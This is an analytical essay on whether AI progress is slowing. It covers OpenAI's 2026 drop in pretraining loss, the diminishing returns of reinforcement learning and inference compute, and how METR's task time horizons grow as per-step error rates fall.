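The simplest explanation is that OpenAI recovered from a two-year failure to scale up pretraining. gw (2026) argues this in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, and industry analysts had already reported the failure. In early 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March, close to METR's break. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. Outsiders think a very large run takes three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for another. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

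This account would explain both the flat stretch and the sudden drop. It fits GPT-4.5 less well, since OpenAI trained that much larger model during those two years and its loss fell. OpenAI may have failed to make such a model cheap enough to build on. If the recovery explains the drop, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare capacity.

Larger runs are part of that account, and a rough calculation shows how much they might explain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That rate would multiply compute by about 370 between GPT-4's release and November 2026. With the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, this increase would leave about 40 percent of GPT-4's reducible loss. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's dataset were 0.50, GPT-4's reducible loss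 would be 0.41, and the predicted loss for late 2026 would be 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.41, or about 0.66. That is well below the 0.76 of the model that achieved the results in mathematics.

If the irreducible loss were 0.66, the predicted loss would be 0.76, which is what OpenAI reports for that model. OpenAI would be ahead of the compute trend only if the irreducible loss were above 0.66, and it can't be much above that if models reach 0.68 to 0.70, as Pachocki expects. The exponents for code may differ from those for web text, and OpenAI's compute may not have grown as fast as the field's. Even so, the loss could fall seven times faster than before and still be no lower than an ordinary scaling law would have predicted in 2023.

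Better algorithms would matter more, because they could keep lowering the loss without ever larger budgets. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, by analogy with the sudden run of results in mathematics. Huxiu reports some early signs. One researcher who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra said the key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another said an idea for an algorithm only worked after Codex suggested changes.

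Given the timing, AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of the drop. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 percent. The models released in February and March came from research done earlier, when the agents were presumably weaker. AI assistance may have mattered more for GPT-6.2.

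The effects of better algorithms and larger scale are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute. If a company adopts such a method and enlarges its runs at the same time, the resulting gain can't be attributed to either change alone.

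A change in the training data could lower the loss on this test without making models better at predicting text in general. OpenAI tests on code, so adding code to the training data should lower this loss more than the loss on novels or legal documents. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pretraining still improves, but mentions the share of code in the training data as something companies adjust. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, argued against relying on a single average loss because any body of text mixes many kinds of language. They built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 of these kinds.

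For the same reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmark scores rather than loss on a fixed dataset to compare small models trained on different collections of text. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They acknowledge that data may not be the larger factor for very large models, but their result shows that changing the data can have a large effect.

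A larger share of code would explain the timing only if OpenAI had increased it sharply around the turn of 2026. Coding was already one of the main commercial uses of language models in 2024 and 2025, when the loss on this test hardly moved. The share of code may well have contributed to the drop, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

### Could the shape be an artefact?

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o introduced o200k. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could therefore hide a real improvement between 2023 and 2025, but it could not produce the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

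Toby Ord has said that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI says that the held-out dataset is small. A small test set affects comparisons between models less than it affects any single model's loss. If it contains unusually difficult code, every model's loss goes up, and the differences between them stay much the same. But a small sample of one company's code may use libraries and coding habits that later models learned from more recent training data. Their loss would then fall further than the improvement in their general skill would explain.

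Capability scores offer a partial check. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2 in February and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March. That is about 15 points a year, close to the frontier's rate of 14 since reasoning models appeared. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so a modest change in the rate could not be detected over such a short period. But the first models after the break show no jump in capability to match the sevenfold change in slope.

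### Whether Anthropic's acceleration is the same event

METR has also found faster progress at Anthropic, though the two findings may not confirm each other. A METR report published in early November 2026 estimated that the overall capability of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) concludes from the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

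nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's capability trend doubled its pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason, and most people attributed that to reinforcement learning on reasoning. Anthropic's later doubling may be the same change arriving a year late. In that case it would be a single step up in pace, with no reason to expect another.

Neither explanation of Anthropic's capability trend accounts for the break in OpenAI's loss trend. OpenAI measured its models before reinforcement learning, and Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. The break must therefore come from pretraining or from how OpenAI measured the loss. It also appears about four months after Anthropic's. AI-assisted research could have contributed to both breaks, but the resemblance between the two curves is weak evidence for a common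 cause.

### Data that would decide between the explanations

Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful single addition. The models of 2023 and 2026 would fall on one smooth curve if OpenAI only resumed scaling, but the newer models would have a lower loss than that curve predicts for their compute if its methods improved. Training the 2023 and 2026 recipes at several sizes would show how much of the improvement appears only in large runs.

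Measuring the loss on other kinds of text would test the influence of code. If it fell similarly on fiction, scientific papers and other companies' software, a change in the training mix would be an unlikely cause. OpenAI could rule out the tokenizer as a cause by reporting the loss per character, and remove the error in the dates by stating when each pretraining run ended. Only the comparison of recipes would require new training.

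Models released in 2027 will provide a further test, even if OpenAI publishes only their loss. If the faster progress in 2026 was a recovery from the 2024 slowdown, it should run out, whereas improvements that come from AI speeding up research should continue and perhaps grow.

### Which claims of a wall survive

OpenAI's figures show that later models have a much lower loss than GPT-4 on the same code files. The figures refute the claim that pretraining had permanently stopped improving models by 2024 and, at least for code, the idea that GPT-4 had already learned nearly everything that prediction could teach it. GPT-4.5 was evidence against both claims when it appeared, but nobody outside OpenAI could see its loss.

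The reports of late 2024 were still partly right, because pretraining at OpenAI seems to have slowed. The loss of its main models barely improved from 2023 to the end of 2025, and GPT-4.5, its one much larger model, did not last as a product. The slowdown does not show that the scaling laws failed, because OpenAI has published neither its forecast for GPT-4.5 nor the model's compute, and whether the model fell short of that forecast is still unknown.

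The figures have little bearing on the limits of data and cost that the AI100 panel described. Sutskever's December 2024 prediction that pretraining would end because there is only one internet also remains open, since OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the recent improvement came from new data. The claim that the whole industry slowed in 2024 is still largely untested, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are based on different tokenizers and Google, the third company in Bloomberg's report, has not published a comparable series.

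## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

The loss figures leave out the large gains from reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's loss barely changed between 2023 and the end of 2025, but its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Much of future progress therefore depends on whether post-training and reasoning can keep producing such gains.

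### How a model learns from checked answers

In RL on checkable problems, the model attempts each problem several times, picking tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program scores each attempt, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

In a common method called GRPO, the size and direction of the adjustment for attempt i depend on

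A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is the attempt's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all attempts at that problem. If a model succeeds in two attempts out of eight, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each success then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model a worked solution. Over many problems, the training strengthens whatever habits lead to right answers, such as checking a step or giving up on a bad approach.

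If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1 percent, that happens 92 percent of the time. RL therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also extracts little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token of text, while in RL a solution thousands of tokens long may be graded only once, as right or wrong. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimates that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per arithmetic operation as pretraining does.

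### How inference compute improves an answer

A network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, so it can do more work on a problem by writing more tokens before it answers. Each new token can build on the intermediate results already written, which lets the network split a calculation too long for one step into a series of shorter ones.

RL trains a model to use longer reasoning well. Ord finds that in the first reasoning models, RL notably improved performance even when the reasoning stayed the same length. But most of the improvement came from the model's new ability to use chains of reasoning about 30 times longer.

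Inference compute can also be used to make several attempts at a problem. If each attempt independently has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3, ten attempts include a right answer 97 percent of the time. The real figure is lower, because a model's attempts at the same problem tend to repeat the same mistakes.

A person or a program still has to select the right attempt. For software, tests can often do this. For a question with a short answer, the system can choose the most common answer, which works even at p = 0.3 if the wrong answers are scattered. But if the same wrong answer appears in 40 percent of attempts, making more attempts increases the chance that the system chooses it. For a business plan or a legal argument, there may be no good check.

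### GPT-4o and o3

Anthropic's reply to OpenAI compares several OpenAI models to show what loss does not measure. In the table below, the losses and the scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
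| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by about 0.002, while the score rose by 22 points on one index and 18 on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so the 18-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between those two models.

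In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of RL, because o3 also writes far more tokens per answer and OpenAI may have changed other parts of post-training. Ordinary updates seem to have mattered much less. Three versions of GPT-4o from May to November 2024 differ by less than a point on Epoch AI's index.

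Pretraining still contributed, as GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored about nine or ten points higher without long reasoning. But o3 beat GPT-4.5 by a similar margin despite having a higher loss. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index with almost the same loss.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides a cleaner case because it built its reasoning model, R1, on the same pretrained model as V3. Epoch AI gives V3 a score of 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, 139.7. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3 using training techniques from R1, and the new version scored 137.1 without reasoning at length before answering. The margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that a model keeps some of its gains from RL when it answers without long reasoning.

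### How fast the returns diminish

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the logarithm of the compute used for inference in the other.

OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each covered a roughly 100-fold increase. Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while extra RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At the RL rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much compute. A chart from the launch of o3 supports this estimate, showing accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

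These slopes imply that ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as three times the reasoning tokens. Ord checked this against later models. If o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance, which fits OpenAI's published comparison. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, also fits if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3.

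Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so an improvement the size of one GPT step would take about a million times more RL compute.

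The million-fold figure is much less certain than the slopes behind it. It depends on the exchange rate between inference and pretraining compute, and small errors in that rate have large effects. One of the two earlier estimates of the rate came from programs that played the board game Hex. If a 100-fold increase in inference compute were enough to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, the figure would be 10,000 instead of a million. The slopes themselves come mostly from one competition and one company, and they describe the middle of the range, where accuracy rises fastest. Ord presumes that the straight lines are the central part of an S-curve.

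A study led by researchers at Meta tested that shape directly. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and fitted their results with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the share of held-out problems the model solves, R₀ is its score at the start and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a run that uses ten times M reaches 91 percent of the possible gain, and a run that uses a hundred times M reaches 99 percent. The last tenfold increase buys only 8 percent of it.

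RL therefore saturates, at least when a developer keeps the model, the method and the kind of problem fixed. Different methods had different ceilings, but many of the adjustments that researchers argue about changed only how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Larger models and longer reasoning raised the ceiling. The curves were regular enough for the team to forecast a much longer run from its early part.

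*To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason not to treat any single RL curve as permanent. It compared GRPO with an older method, PPO, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. With little compute, the critic saved enough attempts to make up for the compute it used. With a lot of compute, GRPO could match PPO while using less of it. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches of attempts to catch up. A developer who picked a method from small experiments could therefore scale up the wrong one and get worse returns than the other would have given.

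### Were the gains a one-time catch-up?

Poor returns did not matter much at first, because RL started with very little compute. According to Ord, the first reasoning models used so little RL that their total training compute was something like 1.01 times that of the base model. A company could multiply RL compute by ten several times before the total changed much. The table below shows a series of these tenfold increases, with pretraining compute set to 1.

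| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row gives the same improvement as roughly tripling the number of reasoning tokens. The second row takes very little compute, but the fourth takes more than five times the whole previous training budget.

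In July 2025 xAI showed a chart in which its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold while total training compute had at most doubled. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by a million, which he compares to replacing each of the 200,000 processors in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. He thought one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be affordable, but that RL could no longer be scaled cheaply after that.

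Longer reasoning has a similar history. Going from no visible reasoning to thousands of tokens was a large step that companies can't repeat at the same price. A company trains a model once but pays for reasoning each time someone uses it. Frontier developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so Ord considers a 30-fold increase in the cost of each answer a serious burden. He also distinguishes giving a model more time from making it more intelligent, and thinks developers may no longer be able to turn more compute into greater intelligence.

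The argument about costs is sound, but it predicts slower growth in RL, not an end to it. Suppose RL already takes a large share of training compute and total training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models since 2020. By Ord's rule, each year of RL growth would then help as much as using 2.2 times as many reasoning tokens. That would be much slower than the step from o1 to o3, which was equivalent to using about three times as many tokens and came only four months after OpenAI released the full version of o1.

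Better methods could make up part of the difference. If they tripled the efficiency of RL each year, as they have roughly done for pretraining, effective RL compute would grow 15-fold a year, equivalent to 3.9 times as many tokens. Nobody has shown that RL will keep improving at that rate, and a forecast that relies on that rate assumes part of what is in dispute.

Better pretraining should also make RL more productive. If a stronger base model solves a problem 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the chance that eight attempts all fail drops from 92 to 43 percent, so far fewer attempts are wasted. A company that has used up the easy gains from RL on one base model can start again with a better one. Because the two stages of training complement each other in this way, treating them as separate sources of progress makes the limit look firmer than it is.

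Scores since 2024 fit both a one-time jump and a continuing advance. OpenAI's standard models up to GPT-5.2 are useful here because their loss barely changed. On Epoch AI's index, the score rose by 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, when long reasoning was new, and by 11 points in the following year, from o1 to GPT-5.2. Progress after the jump was slower, but still faster than the 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models on the same index. Each score could be off by a few points, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

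The best score on the index has also continued to rise since Ord's forecast, from 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model beat that score in the next two months, when Epoch AI's data end, but gaps of that length are normal. The rise rules out a general stall in the eight months after the forecast. It doesn't refute Ord's narrower claim about RL, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again in February 2026, and better pretraining probably produced some of the gain.

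### Separating the two sources of gain

Models with published weights make it possible to estimate how much of recent progress came from each stage, since anyone can measure the loss of the base model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this in November 2026 for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The smallest had 8 billion parameters and the largest a trillion. Ivanov fitted

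score = a + b × loss + c × date

where the score is the model's result on Epoch AI's index, the loss is that of the base model and the date is the release date of the finished one. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in how models divide text into tokens. The coefficient c gives the yearly rise in score among models whose base models predict text equally well.

The estimate for c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight score rose over the reasoning era, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. If developers had stopped lowering their models' loss and everything else had gone on as before, open-weight models would have improved about half as fast.

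Ivanov's study is the best available evidence against the strict version of the catch-up argument. All 19 models already used long reasoning, so the data exclude the first jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. Something other than lower loss kept improving models after that jump. The study also addresses Ord's concern that OpenAI's loss figures are misleading because they cover only code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and the choice of text made little difference.

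The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, but it may not separate the effects of loss and date correctly. Newer models tend to have lower loss, so the two effects are hard to tell apart with only 19 models. If the measured loss doesn't fully capture a base model's quality, the formula will attribute some of pretraining's contribution to the date, and the estimate of 6.9 would be too high.

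The date also stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including more RL compute, better RL methods, longer reasoning, training on the answers of stronger models and any tuning towards the benchmarks in the index. Finding out whether adding RL compute still improves results would require measuring its effect separately. A single straight line also cannot show whether the yearly gain was shrinking, as the catch-up argument predicts.

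The 52 percent also compares different groups, since the 6.9 points describe typical models in the sample, including small ones, while the 13.3 points describe only record-setters. Looking at models from a single company could change the result considerably, although 52 percent stayed within the margin of error in each such check. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading companies' closed models. It would be even less certain to apply if those companies agreed to a limit on loss, since they would then work harder on everything the limit didn't cover.

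### Why capability did not jump when the loss fell

If pretraining and post-training both matter, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 should have made the capability indices rise faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's visibly sped up.

In a research note on 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation for the gap between the perplexity of OpenAI's models and their measured capabilities. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so either kind of improvement raises scores, and the balance between the two has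 varied over time among OpenAI's models.

A made-up example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose that before 2026, better use of tokens added 12 points a year to the index and better prediction added 2. From 2026, better use of tokens adds 5 and better prediction adds 9. The index rises by 14 points a year throughout, even though the loss suddenly starts falling much faster in 2026.

METR describes the explanation as a hypothesis, and its notes receive less review than its full reports. Noise in the indices or the narrowness of OpenAI's test data could also explain the mismatch. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had not been flat beforehand.

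If the hypothesis is right, both sides of the argument about RL are partly right. OpenAI's gains from reasoning would have slowed in 2026, as the catch-up argument predicts, but gains from pretraining would have replaced them fast enough to keep overall progress steady. Evaluators could check this by testing OpenAI's 2024 to 2026 models with the same low limit on output tokens. With little room for reasoning, scores should follow the loss more closely, staying fairly flat until early 2026 and then rising steeply.

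## How small gains in reliability become much longer tasks

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that models can complete, whereas a ten-point rise on a capability index shows only that they have improved. The leading models' horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in 2026, which makes progress look much faster than the loss curves do. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a long task needs many steps to go right in a row, so a slightly lower error rate lets a model finish a much longer one.

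### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 automatically scored tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take a person from one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

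METR timed paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. It had no timings for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

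Twelve leading models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted each task about eight times. Each model ran inside a scaffold, a program that lets it execute commands and see the results. The researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent, and in the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80 percent of 24-minute tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks.

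The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each task also has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

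### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2 had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days. Because o3 was well above the line, they suspected that progress had sped up in 2024.

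In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most results stayed within the earlier margins of error (METR 2026). New models soon reached the limits of this set too. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

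METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It used a revised task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from The Information's coverage that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

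These two figures fit METR's older results. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Going from there to 40 hours takes about four doublings, or 15 months at the new rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, which is close to the time that passed. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

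### Why fewer errors mean longer tasks

Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent of each other, the model completes the task with probability p^n. Setting p^n to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For an 80 percent success rate, ln 0.8 replaces ln 0.5.

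| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 10,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's success rate on single steps from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task it can complete, even though the scores make the model look close to its limit. When the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, the number of steps n that a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Scores on a test of short questions can therefore flatten while the time horizon keeps growing. The formula supports the exponential view to the extent that it shows small gains on short tests are poor evidence of a slowdown in what models can do.

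But it doesn't explain why the horizon grows exponentially. For the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate per step has to halve in the same time, a cut of 70 percent a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months requires a cut of 90 percent a year. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a fourfold yearly increase in compute removes only 19 percent of the reducible loss. If the error rate fell in proportion to that loss, the horizon would double only about every 3.3 years. The error rate need not fall in proportion, but the gap is so wide that pretraining at that pace probably could not have produced the trend by itself. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates for the rest.

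Recovering from mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes can complete tasks of the same length as one that gets 99.9 percent right. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The failures that Kwa and colleagues examined suggest that agents have improved at this. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 failed runs. o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in half of its failures.

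### What happens when a simple task gets longer

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the compounding argument on a task that needs almost no skill. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and did not have to plan, so the only difficulty was avoiding errors over many turns.

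The researchers began with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which answered without any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge. The researchers did not try to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

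The models failed so early because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one they had written themselves. When every total in the record was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that a long record alone can reduce accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with a long record. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the record, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models.

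The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a network to continue a text the way it began, and a wrong total is a plausible continuation of a list of wrong totals. Mistakes make further mistakes more likely, so the formula p^n, with p measured on the first step, overestimates how far such a model will get.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of errors as after a clean one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also help that they work out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing old turns from the record helped ordinary models too, which gives some support to this second explanation. Telling ordinary models to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

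Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly 80 percent of the time. When they had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 handled over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If mistakes were independent, Gemini's result would correspond to 99.81 percent accuracy per step and GPT-5's to 99.99 percent, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

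A few lines of ordinary code could do this task perfectly. The experiment also treats any mistake as final, while a working agent can often go back and fix one. The researchers describe the skill as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in three agent tests that were more realistic. Their results make it more plausible that reasoning models lengthened METR's horizon partly by changing how errors build up.

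### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same arithmetic to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute's worth of a task, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50 percent horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to finish a two-day task. With a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

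The model predicts the horizon at any success rate. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. That ratio is about a quarter, which is within the margin of error of the predicted third. Across the six agents Ord looked at, the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord did not formally test how well the curves fitted, and he does not claim that the failure rate is exactly constant.

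Other METR results are evidence against a single constant failure rate. The half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon three times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but across the language models METR tested it was four to six times shorter, so success falls more gradually with task length than predicted. For a language model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours, the half-life curve gives a 6 percent chance of success on an eight-hour task, while METR's curve gives 23 percent. Ord points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the failure rate were constant within each task.

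The results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks do vary this much. On tasks close to its horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would match on only about 3 percent of tasks, not two-thirds. Many failures therefore come from tasks the model cannot do at all rather than from random slips. A longer horizon must come partly from new skills, which the compounding formula leaves out.

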